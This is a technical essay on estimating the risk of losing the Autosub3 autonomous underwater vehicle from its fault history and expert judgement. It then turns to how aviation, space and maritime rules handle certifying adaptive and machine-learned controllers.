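Loss rates also vary too much between fleets for an average to be useful. Brito and colleagues collected informal figures from manufacturers and developers. Seagliders are small vehicles that travel by changing their buoyancy. By September 2005, eight of the first ten had been lost, but only two of the next twelve. The manufacturer Hydroid had built about 150 vehicles by August 2007 and apparently none had been lost, although one was missing for ten months. At about the same time, only two vehicles had ever attempted missions under an ice shelf. One disappeared on its first mission, and the other, Autosub2, disappeared on its second.

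### A survival curve built from faults

The Autosub2 inquiry criticised the lack of a formal procedure for assessing technical risk, though it found the engineering sound. It recommended a reliability analysis before each future campaign. Scientists already had funding to send Autosub3 under Antarctic ice, so the centre needed a reliability estimate for a vehicle that had never been there.

Gwyn Griffiths, Mario Brito and their colleagues began with the fault history of Autosub3, which had recorded 63 faults on 28 missions of 1.5 to 302.5 kilometres and none on another ten missions. Griffiths had earlier judged alone whether each fault would have led to a loss. Critics considered this too insular, so the team recruited ten outside experts with 1.5 to 24 years of experience.

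Eight of the experts estimated the probability of losing the vehicle given each fault in each of four environments: open water, coastal water, sea ice and an ice shelf. The team defined these environments in some detail. The sea-ice case, for instance, had ice up to 2 metres thick, ridges reaching 15 metres down, and a ship able to break 2-metre ice. The experts also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. They gave 1,863 of the 2,016 possible judgements.

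In one of the faults, the vehicle failed to home in on an acoustic signal and headed off in an uncontrolled direction until the crew stopped it with an acoustic command. The experts' judgements ranged widely:

| Environment | Lowest and highest judgement | Weighted average | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.1% to 10% | 2.1% | 0.65% |
| Coastal water | 0.1% to 20% | 5.2% | 1.6% |
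| Sea ice | 1% to 50% | 15% | 6.5% |
| Ice shelf | 1% to 90% | 48% | 24% |

The weighted average multiplies each probability by the expert's confidence, adds up the results and divides by the total confidence. The logarithmic pool averages logarithms instead, which gives very small probabilities more influence. If one expert answers zero, the combined probability is zero whatever the others answer. In open water this would have eliminated 35 of the 63 faults, so the team used the weighted average.

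The next step turns the combined probabilities into a survival curve. The standard Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive, counts each case as either a death or not. Brito and colleagues modified it to count a fraction of a loss. If fault *i* has a probability *Pᵢ* of causing a loss, and *nᵢ* missions were still under way when they reached the distance at which it occurred, the probability of surviving a distance *r* is

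S(r) = product of (1 − Pᵢ/nᵢ) over all faults at distances below r

Suppose the homing fault occurs at 30 kilometres and 20 missions got that far. For an ice shelf, the curve is multiplied by 1 − 0.48/20, a drop of 2.4 percent. For open water, it drops by about 0.1 percent. The same fault history produces four curves, one for each environment. Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010) later added formulas for the curve's variance and confidence limits in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*.

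The team calculates the risk of a campaign by multiplying the survival probabilities of its missions. If the vehicle has a 0.9 probability of surviving each 60-kilometre trip under an ice shelf, its probability of surviving three is about 0.73.

### What the owner would accept

The campaign in early 2009 was to explore the cavity beneath Pine Island Glacier in Antarctica. The lead scientist specified a minimum and a desired set of missions, each with and without sea ice in front of the glacier. The centre's director, as the vehicle's responsible owner, then set the highest probability of loss he would accept for each. The process bases such a limit on the vehicle's capital, operating and replacement costs.

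The experts fell into two groups, which the team called optimists and pessimists, and it calculated a separate curve for each. Before any measures to reduce the risk, the estimates were far above the limits:

| Planned missions | Probability of loss, optimists | Probability of loss, pessimists | Owner's limit | Monitoring distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum set, no sea ice | 26% | 56% | 10% | 28 km |
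| Minimum set with sea ice | 40% | 81% | 17% | 33 km |
| Desired set, no sea ice | 53% | 86% | 20% | 43 km |
| Desired set with sea ice | 64% | 96% | 23% | 48 km |

The last column refers to the main remedy. On the optimists' curve for an ice shelf, the probability of survival fell by about 0.1 in the first 30 kilometres but by only 0.02 over the next 70. Many faults evidently show up early. The team therefore proposed running the vehicle where the ship could recover it before each trip under the ice. If it travels a distance *m* without trouble, its probability of surviving another *r* kilometres is

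S(m + r)/S(m)

Autosub3 takes nearly eight hours to cover a monitoring distance of 48 kilometres at its normal speed of 1.7 metres per second. The team also excluded one mission's faults from the calculation because engineers had redesigned the actuator that caused them.

With these changes, the estimates met the owner's limits exactly, but only because Brito and colleagues chose each monitoring distance to produce that result. They also applied these measures only to the optimistic curve. For an ice shelf, two of the eight experts were optimists.

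### Pine Island Glacier, 2009

There was no sea ice when the ship arrived. After a test dive, Autosub3 completed three missions, each covering 60 kilometres under the ice. It was supposed to go 60 kilometres in on the next mission, but at 55 kilometres its collision avoidance failed and it hit the ice. It aborted the mission and navigated back to open water with damage to its nose and a sensor. Brito and Griffiths (2009) describe what happened next in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*.

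The vehicle had discovered a ridge some 300 metres high on the seabed, which was important for understanding how warm water reaches the glacier. The scientists asked for two more missions to survey it. Three of the centre's own engineers estimated, on average, a 58 percent probability that a collision like this one would lead to a loss. The team added the new data to the model and estimated the risk at about 5 percent for each extra mission and 9 percent for both. The director authorised the missions, and both succeeded. Autosub3 travelled a total of 510 kilometres under the ice.

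These percentages may be too low. The updated curve was a Weibull distribution, a standard formula for lifetimes:

S(r) = exp(−(r/3055)^0.5716)

Each mission involved about 100 kilometres under the ice after 48 kilometres of monitoring. The curve gives the published risks of 5 percent for each mission and 9 percent for both if the 48 kilometres count as part of the 100. If they are added to the 100, it gives about 8 percent for each mission and 15 percent for both. The director might well have accepted these higher risks too, since his limit for the whole desired set of missions was 20 percent, but they differ from the risks in the assessment.

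### How far to trust the estimates

A safe return is weak evidence that the model was right. Suppose one analyst estimated a 20 percent chance of losing the vehicle and another estimated 50 percent. The vehicle's return multiplies the odds favouring the first estimate over the second by only 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. A later version of the process reconvenes the experts after an expedition to update their estimates by Bayes' rule, but a single expedition can't change them much.

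The experts disagreed widely. For open water, the most pessimistic expert's average judgement was 7.2 percent, 34 times the most optimistic expert's 0.21 percent. The relative disagreement was smaller for the more dangerous environment under an ice shelf, where the averages were 39 and 7.1 percent, a factor of less than 6.

Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about the vehicle. In the worst fault for open water, the vehicle set off on a wrong heading. One expert put the probability of loss at 80 percent because he assumed that the fault occurred 15 kilometres into the mission and that nobody could track the vehicle or order it to surface. Several others assumed that the backup systems worked. Because the team used a weighted average, this expert and one other accounted for 93 percent of the combined estimate of 11 percent. Brito and colleagues made 16 recommendations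 that experts reconsider their answers, one of which contained an apparent typing error. A year later, Brito and Griffiths published the same estimates for the campaign as in the draft.

A larger problem is that the whole fault history came from open water. Experts who imagine those faults happening under ice can account for their more serious consequences, but they can't add faults that only ice would cause. Autosub3's most serious problem at the glacier was a collision with the ice ceiling, which could not have happened in the Irish Sea or off Norway. The experts also judged each fault in isolation, so the curve does not cover combinations such as a navigation error followed by a failed abort.

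Repairs add further uncertainty. Removing an old fault from the history after a redesign assumes that the repair works and introduces no new fault. On one Autosub3 mission, a replacement rudder actuator with a new type of motor and gearbox overheated, melted its internal wiring and seized. The vehicle spent most of the mission circling at depth. The optimists gave this fault a 41 percent chance of causing a loss under an ice shelf. Brito and Dawson (2020) point out that risk management for such vehicles relies heavily on experts' estimates of whether a repair will work, although earlier research had not examined how reliable those estimates are.

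Fault rates also differed between successive Autosub vehicles. Brito and Griffiths count 50 faults in 2,125 kilometres for Autosub2 and 67 in 2,184 kilometres for Autosub3. Mechanical problems caused 2 percent of the faults on Autosub2 and about 30 percent on Autosub3, while the share of human error fell from 22 to 10 percent. Brito and Griffiths attribute the higher fault rate to the severe tests that Autosub3 underwent. That is plausible, but it means that the rate depends on how a vehicle is used as well as how it is built.

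Even so, the method gave the director a better basis for his decision than intuition. It separated the engineers' estimate of the risk from the owner's willingness to accept it, and it identified a way to reduce the risk. The absolute percentages are much less reliable than the conclusion that early faults are common and worth looking for where the ship can still reach the vehicle.

### Adaptive and learned control in the water

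Autosub3's campaign tested a whole vehicle over hundreds of kilometres. Trials of adaptive and learned controllers have been much smaller, and most published ones seem to have taken place in tanks.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University compared an adaptive controller with a simple feedback controller on a remotely operated vehicle in a tank. They found that thruster dynamics missing from the design model could destabilise the adaptation, the same weakness that Rohrs had shown in simulation decades earlier. They addressed this by letting the parameters settle while the simple controller was still controlling the vehicle. The adaptive controller then tracked position better than the simple one, but it did not track velocity better.

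At the University of Girona, a small vehicle used reinforcement learning to follow a cable on the floor of a tank. It learned an initial policy in simulation and kept learning during operation in the water, but the tank had no currents and the researchers could lift the vehicle out at any time.

In 2024, researchers at Woods Hole reported training a network in simulation to control a small vehicle in all six degrees of freedom. Without further tuning, the network performed about as well on the real vehicle as a hand-tuned conventional controller. This approach could save a lot of tuning time, but it gives no safety advantage over the conventional controller. The 2026 tracker for a vehicle with a mechanical arm has run only in a simulator.

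Harbour trials would be a sensible next step because they add tides and murky water while keeping the vehicle within reach of a boat, but controlled comparisons in harbours are hard to find. In the open sea, a Spanish and American team used a learned policy to choose the path of a surface vehicle tracking underwater targets. A conventional autopilot still steered the vehicle, and surface vehicles can use GPS and radio, so the trial supports learned route planning more than learned control at depth.

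There appears to be no published long deep-sea deployment of a controller that keeps learning in service. Xu and colleagues still list certifiable learning-based control as a direction for future research. A tank trial can reveal a delay or a slow thruster, which matter at any depth, but not how a controller behaves after 20 unsupervised hours in a changing current.

### A changing controller and an old fault history

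If the owner of a vehicle like Autosub3 replaces its fixed controller with an adaptive one, much of the history behind the old survival curve remains relevant. A flooded connector, a bad crimp joint or a recovery line around the propeller is as dangerous as before, and such faults make up a large part of Autosub3's record. The Autosub2 inquiry also estimated that the root cause most likely lay in manufacturing or maintenance.

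Other faults involved steering. Autosub3 once headed off uncontrolled because technicians had removed an upward-looking sonar, which unexpectedly affected its navigation. On another mission its depth oscillated by about a metre. Most of the experts who commented considered this harmless, though one warned of a collision if the planned clearance was less than a metre. A new controller would change how often such oscillations occur and how large they are. If it adapts, both may also change from one dive to the next, so the missions would no longer be a sample from a single, unchanging system.

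Adaptation can also keep faults out of the record. On one mission, Autosub3's propeller gradually slowed because of an electrical fault in the motor windings. An adaptive speed controller would probably have raised its command to compensate. The vehicle would have kept its speed, and the operators might have noticed nothing until the motor could no longer respond, much as X-15 pilots did not notice failed components. The trend would appear in a log of the controller's parameters but not in a list of faults that operators noticed.

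The benefit of monitoring is the most fragile part of the old analysis. It depends on the risk per kilometre falling as the mission goes on, which the Weibull exponent of 0.5716 implies because it is below 1. Falling risk fits loose connectors and assembly errors. With parameter drift, the risk rises instead, because drift can build up for hours while the vehicle cruises at constant speed and depth.

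With the published curve, 48 kilometres of monitoring reduces the risk over the next 100 kilometres from 13 to 8 percent. If drift dominates instead, with an exponent of 2 and the same 13 percent risk without monitoring, those 48 kilometres would raise the risk to 24 percent, because the parameters would have drifted further by the time the vehicle went under the ice. Operators could reset the parameters at that point, but the vehicle would lose whatever it had correctly learned about the water.

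## Certification rules and controllers that change in service

Autosub3's owner could accept a one-in-ten chance of losing the vehicle because it carried nobody and belonged to his organisation. An airliner manufacturer does not have that freedom, because a government regulator must certify the design before the aircraft enters service. Nobody can measure a rate of one failure per billion hours before then, so the regulator relies heavily on evidence about how engineers developed the software. The rules for producing that evidence assume that engineers know in advance what the software will do. That assumption is only partly true of a neural network, and even less true of a controller that changes its own parameters in flight.

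### From a hazard to an assurance level

The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) write their safety regulations in terms of results. Equipment must perform its intended function, and failures with worse effects must be less likely. Manufacturers usually show compliance by following industry standards. The main ones are SAE International's ARP4754B, for aircraft and their systems, and DO-178C, for software, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011.

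Engineers begin with a hazard assessment, listing the aircraft's functions and considering what would happen if each one failed. If the elevator suddenly moved fully down near the ground, the result would be catastrophic, so the software that commands it needs assurance level A. If a program recommends a poor cruising altitude, the flight burns more fuel and the crew has slightly more work, which is a minor effect that calls for level D.

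| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178C | Code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | Every decision |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000, as a guide | 26 | No minimum |
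| E | None | No limit | 0 | No minimum |

Engineers calculate these probabilities mainly from hardware failure rates. For software, level A in DO-178C sets how much development evidence the regulator expects, not a failure rate, so developers do not have to make the measurement that Butler and Finelli showed to be infeasible.

ARP4754B lets designers use redundancy to lower the level of individual parts. If a catastrophe would require two independent controllers to fail, each may need only level B. Designers must show that the two are independent, which is difficult for software, as Knight and Leveson showed with 27 versions of one program.

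The level depends on what a function does, so engineers can assign one to a neural network as easily as to any other program. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which sets out the agency's plans for machine learning on aircraft, accepts this as a starting point. Engineers also list the ways each component can fail, which is harder for a neural network. They know that a valve can stick open or closed, but the FAA warns that they may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour.

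If parameters change in flight, a temporary fault can also have lasting effects. In the earlier roll-rate example, sensor noise moved the feedback parameter by about 0.1 every second, from −4 toward the stability limit at −26. If a loose connector causes this noise for three minutes and then makes good contact again, the parameter will stay near −22 for as long as the aircraft flies level, even though every sensor now works. An analyst who considers the fault over when the sensor recovers will miss that the parameter is still close to the stability limit.

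Adaptation also complicates the use of redundant channels. Level A systems typically run several identical channels and switch off any that disagrees with the rest. Because each channel reads its own sensors, the channels' adaptive parameters can drift apart until a healthy channel appears faulty. Engineers already correct a milder form of this problem in integrators by exchanging values between channels, but the exchange can let a fault in one channel spread to the others.

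### Requirements traced to code

Under DO-178C, developers break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code directly from them. A rule that the autopilot must not pitch the nose faster than 3 degrees per second might lead to a specification for a limiter, and then to a few lines of code. Developers record these links in both directions, so an assessor can trace a requirement to its code and tests, or a line of code back to its requirement. Code that serves no requirement is a warning sign, because developers may not have considered what it could do.

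A designer can write requirements for a whole network but cannot derive its weights from them. According to the FAA, the traceability links between requirements and code break here because the trained network takes the place of the lowest-level requirements. A programmer can still trace the code to a description of the network, but nobody can say which part of a pitch-rate requirement a particular weight serves.

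EASA's approach, learning assurance, shifts much of the scrutiny to the data and the training process. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains it in a comparison of the American and European approaches. Applicants must show that their data are accurate, complete and suited to the intended operating conditions. They must record how each version of the network was produced from those data, and measure its performance on separate data. They must also provide a numerical bound on how much worse the network could perform on new inputs.

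A simple bound of this kind applies to a network that no longer changes. If engineers test it on *n* independent cases, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* its true error rate exceeds the measured rate by no more than

√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

With 10,000 cases and a *δ* of 1 percent, this is 1.5 percentage points. Better bounds exist for rare errors, but they also require the test cases to come from the same distribution as the cases in service. A controller partly determines which states the aircraft enters, so data recorded under one controller may not represent the states the aircraft will enter under another.

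If the controller keeps learning, the bound applies only to an earlier version of the network. The current version has also learned from data that nobody has checked for accuracy or completeness.

According to *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a study for NASA, the underlying obstacle is that civil certification expects engineers to specify and verify correct behaviour completely before operation. They would therefore have to specify how an adaptive controller adapts. A requirement might state that within 5 seconds of losing half the elevator's effectiveness, the controller must hold the pitch angle to within 2 degrees. Another might set a minimum delay margin for every parameter value the controller can reach.

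Requirements like these apply to the whole aircraft as much as to its software. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), an FAA-funded study, therefore focuses largely on system-level solutions, applied before requirements reach the programmers. Even a perfectly implemented update law can make an aircraft unstable if the law is wrong for that aircraft.

### Tests and structural coverage

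Developers test the software against its requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests run. At level A they need modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program sounds a warning when the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up, three tests are enough: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up. Only the first should trigger the warning, and comparing it with each of the others isolates one condition.

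This measurement can reveal code that no test has exercised and that may not correspond to any requirement. It reveals almost nothing about a neural network, because the network's program repeats the same few operations for every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can achieve 100 percent coverage. In a network with 300 ReLUs, that test would exercise only one of up to 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive nodes.

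Transferring a network to the aircraft adds another source of error, because a flight computer often stores numbers less precisely than the computer used for training. In its guidance, EASA asks applicants to show that the conversion does not degrade the network's behaviour. If the flight computer stores weights between −1 and 1 in 8 bits, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart. When a controller learns in flight, rounding can erase any update smaller than half that step. The controller may then stop learning, even if it learned well in simulation.

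A typical feedforward network performs the same number of operations for every input, so engineers can predict its running time more easily than that of a program with many branches. A controller that also retrains itself keeps this predictability only if each update uses a fixed amount of computation.

A controller that changes also makes test results harder to interpret, since its parameters may be different the next time it performs the same manoeuvre. Engineers can reset the parameters before every test, but then they test the controller only as it was before it learned anything. If they instead try every combination of ten values for each of five parameters, each test has 100,000 starting points. A 20-second hardware-in-the-loop test would take about 23 days to run from all of them.

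### Configuration control

Before approval, the developer fixes a version of the software, gives it a part number and records exactly how to reproduce it. Investigators can then find out which program was running when an accident happened. Any change to the approved version requires an analysis of which evidence it invalidates. Under EASA's guidance, moving an approved network to a different computer also requires a new impact analysis.

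The neural network on NASA's F-15 updated its weights 80 times a second. If each set of weights counted as a version, a two-hour flight would produce up to 576,000 versions. Two aircraft that were identical when they left the factory might respond differently after a week. Investigators would need a recording of the weights as well as the part number.

Advocates of adaptive control can reasonably argue that regulators should approve the code with its update law and treat the changing parameters as part of the controller's state, not as new versions. The integrator in an ordinary autopilot also changes at every step, and nobody calls each value a new version. The adaptive controller that estimated an ocean current in the hovering example was mathematically a fixed PI controller.

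The argument is correct, but it helps only if engineers can show that every reachable value is safe. They can do this for one integrator with a fixed limit, but the closed-loop verification tools described earlier are far from able to do it for a network with 13,000 changing weights.

### Learned and learning systems in the rules

The FAA distinguishes learned systems, which stay fixed in operation, from learning systems, which keep adapting. Engineers can assess a learned system during design, as they do other equipment. They may collect data in service and train a better version, but each new version needs its own assurance before they install it. The time this takes limits how often they can update the system.

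The FAA says that nobody can qualify every version of a learning system, so developers would have to assure the learning process itself. It regards such systems as a research topic and suggests that they may need new regulations, with continuous performance monitoring or repeated certification. Read literally, the FAA's definition of a learning system could include both a classical adaptive controller with one changing gain and a network that alters all its weights, although the two need very different evidence.

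EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. EASA describes the paper's objectives as usable and can apply them to individual projects, but does not present them as definitive guidance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning, in which the training data include the correct answers. It also excludes level A and level B components. A reinforcement-learning controller for an airliner's elevator would be ineligible on both grounds, even if its weights were frozen.

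On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed rules in NPA 2025-07. The agency told the aviation publisher Halldale that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage (*Navigating the Runway*). Developers would have to train new versions offline and introduce them through a documented change process. The proposal also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to a summary by the drone website 120magl (*How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*).

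These rules are not yet in force. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

EASA also published a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and advanced automation (in which the human user may be remote or absent). Adding reinforcement learning does not imply permission to learn in service. For example, the Naval Research Laboratory's controller for the Astrobee robot used reinforcement learning but did not learn during its test. Neither EASA's announcement of Issue 03 nor the summary that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of Asian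 and Pacific regulators mentions learning in service. The clearest statement of the agency's position is therefore still the one it made about the November proposal.

SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and ground systems, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025)). They missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

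The same page lists 30 June 2027 as the target date for a separate report on reinforcement learning, which will include a gap analysis of what the standard does not cover. Developers of learned flight controllers may therefore receive the general standard before anyone has determined how much of it suits their method.

The airworthiness regulations bind manufacturers, whereas ARP4754B and DO-178C describe ways of complying that regulators accept. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) likewise describes its contents as recommendations. A manufacturer may propose another way of complying, such as using the Overarching Properties instead of the DO-178C objectives, but must persuade the regulator that it is adequate. The FAA usually settles novel questions in an issue paper for a single project, and EASA uses certification review items and special conditions.

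### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The best-documented American precedent is a program from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that requires much more computation. Collins chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could work out, at little risk to flights, what evidence is needed to certify a network.

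Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins gave the FAA a paper on the network's design, operational design domain, training data and test results. The two sides then agreed on how Collins would show compliance, and the FAA recorded the method in an approved issue paper covering several equipment standards. One of the comparison's three writers works for Collins, so the account comes partly from the applicant.

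The agreement is a precedent for approving a frozen network within the existing regulations, but a much weaker one for approving a flight controller. Pilots have minutes to compare the adviser's recommended altitude with their own plan and reject it. If a network moves an elevator 50 times a second, the aircraft may respond to a bad command before anyone notices. The adviser also has no feedback loop that could make its errors grow into an oscillation.

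Collins also had a reference for checking the network's answers, which was the original algorithm. Engineers can run both on a million simulated flights and look for large differences. A controller for an unfamiliar kind of damage has no such reference, because developers want it for situations where they don't have a good answer themselves.

The consequences of failure differ just as much. If a minor failure is allowed once in 1,000 hours, about 3,000 failure-free hours would support the claim, compared with 3 billion for a catastrophic failure. Level D also has no minimum for structural coverage, so the agreement did not have to solve the coverage problem for level A.

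The FAA hopes to gain experience with low-risk functions and move gradually to more critical ones. Small drones may be the best place to make that transition. The agency suggests that level D could be appropriate even for drone systems whose failure might cause a loss of control, since a small drone carries nobody and does limited damage. A learned controller could accumulate flight hours in a real feedback loop, but those hours would provide little evidence about an airliner's structure, actuators or passengers.

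It is unclear whether Europe has a comparable precedent. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to issue its first formal machine-learning approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 summary lists guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved product. An approved product may still exist, because the agency works through individual projects and the summary is not a register of certificates.

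### Spacecraft and underwater vehicles

NASA was able to fly its F-15 with a learning network because it decides on the airworthiness of its own research aircraft. Similarly, the organisation that pays for a spacecraft mission usually also decides how much risk to accept.

European space projects commonly use the standards of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS). These become binding when a customer, such as the European Space Agency, writes them into a contract, and the customer can adapt them to the mission. ECSS sorts software into criticality categories A to D, much as aviation does, but its categories also take into account the loss of a mission, even if nobody is hurt. The 2024 ECSS handbook on machine learning gives advice rather than contractual requirements.

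NASA sets its own software rules and lets designated officials approve exceptions. The rules require full MC/DC coverage for safety-critical software components, so neural networks pose the same difficulty as in aviation. NASA also sorts science payloads into four risk classes, from class A for costly flagship missions to class D, which accepts a higher chance of failure in exchange for lower cost. A learned controller is more likely to be used first on a class D payload.

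The FAA licenses private US launches and re-entries to protect people on the ground. It limits the expected number of public casualties to 1 in 10,000 per launch. This limit does not cover damage to the spacecraft, so a controller that ruins a satellite after a safe launch can still satisfy it.

Spacecraft operators have long changed software in service. They can test a new version on a ground replica, transmit it and return to the old version if the new one does not work as intended. This resembles the offline updates that EASA would allow. The operators choose which version to run, although the spacecraft's computer may restore an earlier one by itself after a fault.

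At sea, classification societies such as DNV, Lloyd's Register and the American Bureau of Shipping set technical rules and inspect vessels against them. Their international association divides ships' computer systems into three categories by the consequences of failure, and requires a controlled process for changing them. DNV has rules for underwater vehicles and a recommended practice for systems that use AI. Flag states or insurers may require classification, but the owner of an uncrewed research vehicle can often do without it.

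Even vehicles with people aboard have operated without this scrutiny. OceanGate carried paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in *Titan*, which no classification society had classed. *Titan* imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard. The accident shows how much a safety rule's effect depends on whether operators must follow it, though the cause of the implosion was structural and so is no evidence about control software.

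| Vehicle | Who accepts the risk | What usually binds the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | FAA or EASA | Airworthiness regulations |
| NASA spacecraft | NASA | NASA's own requirements, with approved exceptions |
| European Space Agency spacecraft | The agency, as customer | ECSS standards named in the contract |
| Private US launch vehicle | FAA for the public, the operator for the mission | Launch licence |
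| Classed submersible | Owner, often with conditions from the flag state and insurer | Rules of the classification society |
| Uncrewed research vehicle | Owner | The owner's procedures and any insurance conditions |

These arrangements make early trials of adaptive controllers much easier in space and under the sea than on airliners, but they also make the results harder to apply to airliners. A trial whose owner accepts a 10 percent chance of losing the vehicle does not produce the evidence needed by a regulator who expects at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

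### Freezing the controller before approval

The simplest way to approve a learned controller is to stop it changing. Engineers can then verify one version, install it everywhere and investigate any failure by running the same version again. Only this approach fits both EASA's stated position and the FAA's current plans for learned systems. It suits vehicles whose variations engineers can reproduce in training, such as changes in fuel or cargo.

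Operators can still update a controller between missions, but testing each update takes time. An operator who released a new version every month and repeated a 299-mission test each time would need 3,588 test missions a year. An impact analysis can reduce this number by showing that some of the earlier evidence still applies. This is harder to show for a retrained network, because training may change every weight, even when the developer wants to correct only one behaviour.

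The main objection to freezing a controller is that it may not cope with the conditions adaptation was meant to handle, such as ice on a wing or an uncharted current. A network with memory reduces this problem, but its behaviour may be hard to predict even with frozen weights.

### Approving a range of parameters

A regulator could approve an adaptive controller for every parameter value within fixed limits. DO-178C offers a partial precedent in its rules for parameter data items, which are files of values that the software reads, such as a table of gains. Developers can verify such a file separately from the program if they have shown that the program handles every permitted file correctly, and if they can verify the behaviour that the file's contents produce. Engineers might extend this approach to values that the controller chooses, if it has only a few adjustable coefficients and a projection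 algorithm keeps them within the limits.

This approach works best for a frozen network with a few changing coefficients, like Neural-Fly's, or for a conventional controller with one or two adaptive gains, because engineers can search the whole range of values before flight. The controller can still adapt quickly within known limits, and nobody has to approve each new value.

The difficulty is that a loop can be stable at every fixed setting and still become unstable when the settings change. Suppose two numbers, *p* and *q*, describe a plant's deviation from its desired state, and the controller can switch between two settings:

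- Setting 1: the next *p* is 2*q*, and the next *q* is 0.
- Setting 2: the next *p* is 0, and the next *q* is 2*p*.

If the controller keeps either setting constant, both numbers reach zero within two steps. But if the plant starts with *p* = 0 and *q* = 1 and the controller alternates between the settings, *p* is 2 after one step, and *q* is 4 after two steps and 16 after four. An assessor who approved each setting separately would therefore have approved a controller that is unstable when it switches between them.

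The controller in this example is safe if it must keep each setting for at least two steps, because the deviation disappears before the controller can switch again. In a real controller, a limit on how quickly parameters change can serve the same purpose. However, the limit may prevent the controller from responding in time to sudden damage. The permitted range may also exclude the value that the damaged vehicle needs.

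### Approving the update procedure

A third possibility is to approve the procedure that produces and checks new parameters. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts plans in which the manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. An aviation regulator could similarly specify the training data, the tests and the conditions for restoring the previous version.

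The procedure would suit a fleet that returns regularly to base. Engineers could combine data from many aircraft, retrain a network on the ground and check it with an independent program. They would not need a full certification project for each update, and data from one aircraft's encounter with rare weather could benefit all the others. The procedure is also the closest existing model for what the FAA means by assuring the learning itself.

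But small risks add up over many updates. Suppose each update has a 1 percent chance of being unsafe and still passing every check. With weekly updates, the chance that at least one unsafe update reaches the fleet within two years is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁴ ≈ 65%

Reducing this to 1 percent requires a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that any given update is unsafe and passes. To demonstrate that figure with 95 percent confidence, developers would need about 30,000 independent updates with no unsafe update passing. They could generate many updates in simulation, but the result would then depend on how well the simulator represented the aircraft.

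Developers can also run a proposed controller in shadow mode, where it calculates commands that the aircraft does not carry out. mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) describes shadow operations as one source of evidence in EASA's Issue 03. Shadow operations can expose obviously wrong commands at little risk, but they cannot show how the aircraft would respond to the new controller over time, because the old one is still flying it.

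The approach is much less convincing for updates in flight. The procedure would have to train, test and accept a new controller within seconds, without an engineer to notice an unexpected result. If the training and test data come from the same faulty sensor, an unsafe update may pass because both contain the same error.

### Relying on a monitor

The remaining option is to let the controller change freely and approve the components that can overrule it. The ASTM practice described earlier follows this principle. DO-178C sets a related precedent with user-modifiable software, which an airline may change without the manufacturer's review if protected software prevents the change from affecting safety. A learning controller would fit that category only if the protected software worked under every permitted condition.

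This approach gives developers the most freedom, since they can change the controller as often as they like. It works especially well if the vehicle has a simple, reliable way to escape danger, as an undamaged F-16 does when it can pull up to avoid hitting the ground.

In the wing-damage example, however, the backup could not fly the aircraft after the damage that designers wanted the controller to adapt to. A high assurance level for the monitor would not have helped, and it also does not guarantee that the monitor's limits are correct.

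American research supports the approach, but not as a complete solution. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) examined methods including runtime monitoring and plans for handling failures. It still called for new standards, new certification processes and further research on real-time monitoring.

Developers can combine these approaches, as NASA did on the F-15 with weight limits, a monitor and new configuration files between flights. A commercial manufacturer could use the same design, but it would have to prove to a regulator that the limits and monitor were adequate, and it could not rely on a test pilot to take over.

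## Combining scarce evidence into a safety case

A developer who has a proof, a simulation campaign, a monitor and a few dozen missions still has to explain why together they are enough. Developers usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Writing down the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion lets other people look for mistakes in it.

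### A case for one adaptive controller

Suppose an underwater vehicle surveys the seabed. Its controller adjusts three drag coefficients during the dive, and projection keeps them within fixed limits. If the vehicle comes too close to the seabed, a monitor releases a weight and the vehicle floats up. The owner will use the controller if the developer can support the claim that, on surveys in open water with currents below 0.5 metres per second, the controller causes the loss of the vehicle on fewer than 1 percent of missions.

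The developer divides the claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. For each one, a reviewer asks what could make the conclusion wrong even if the evidence is genuine. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater.

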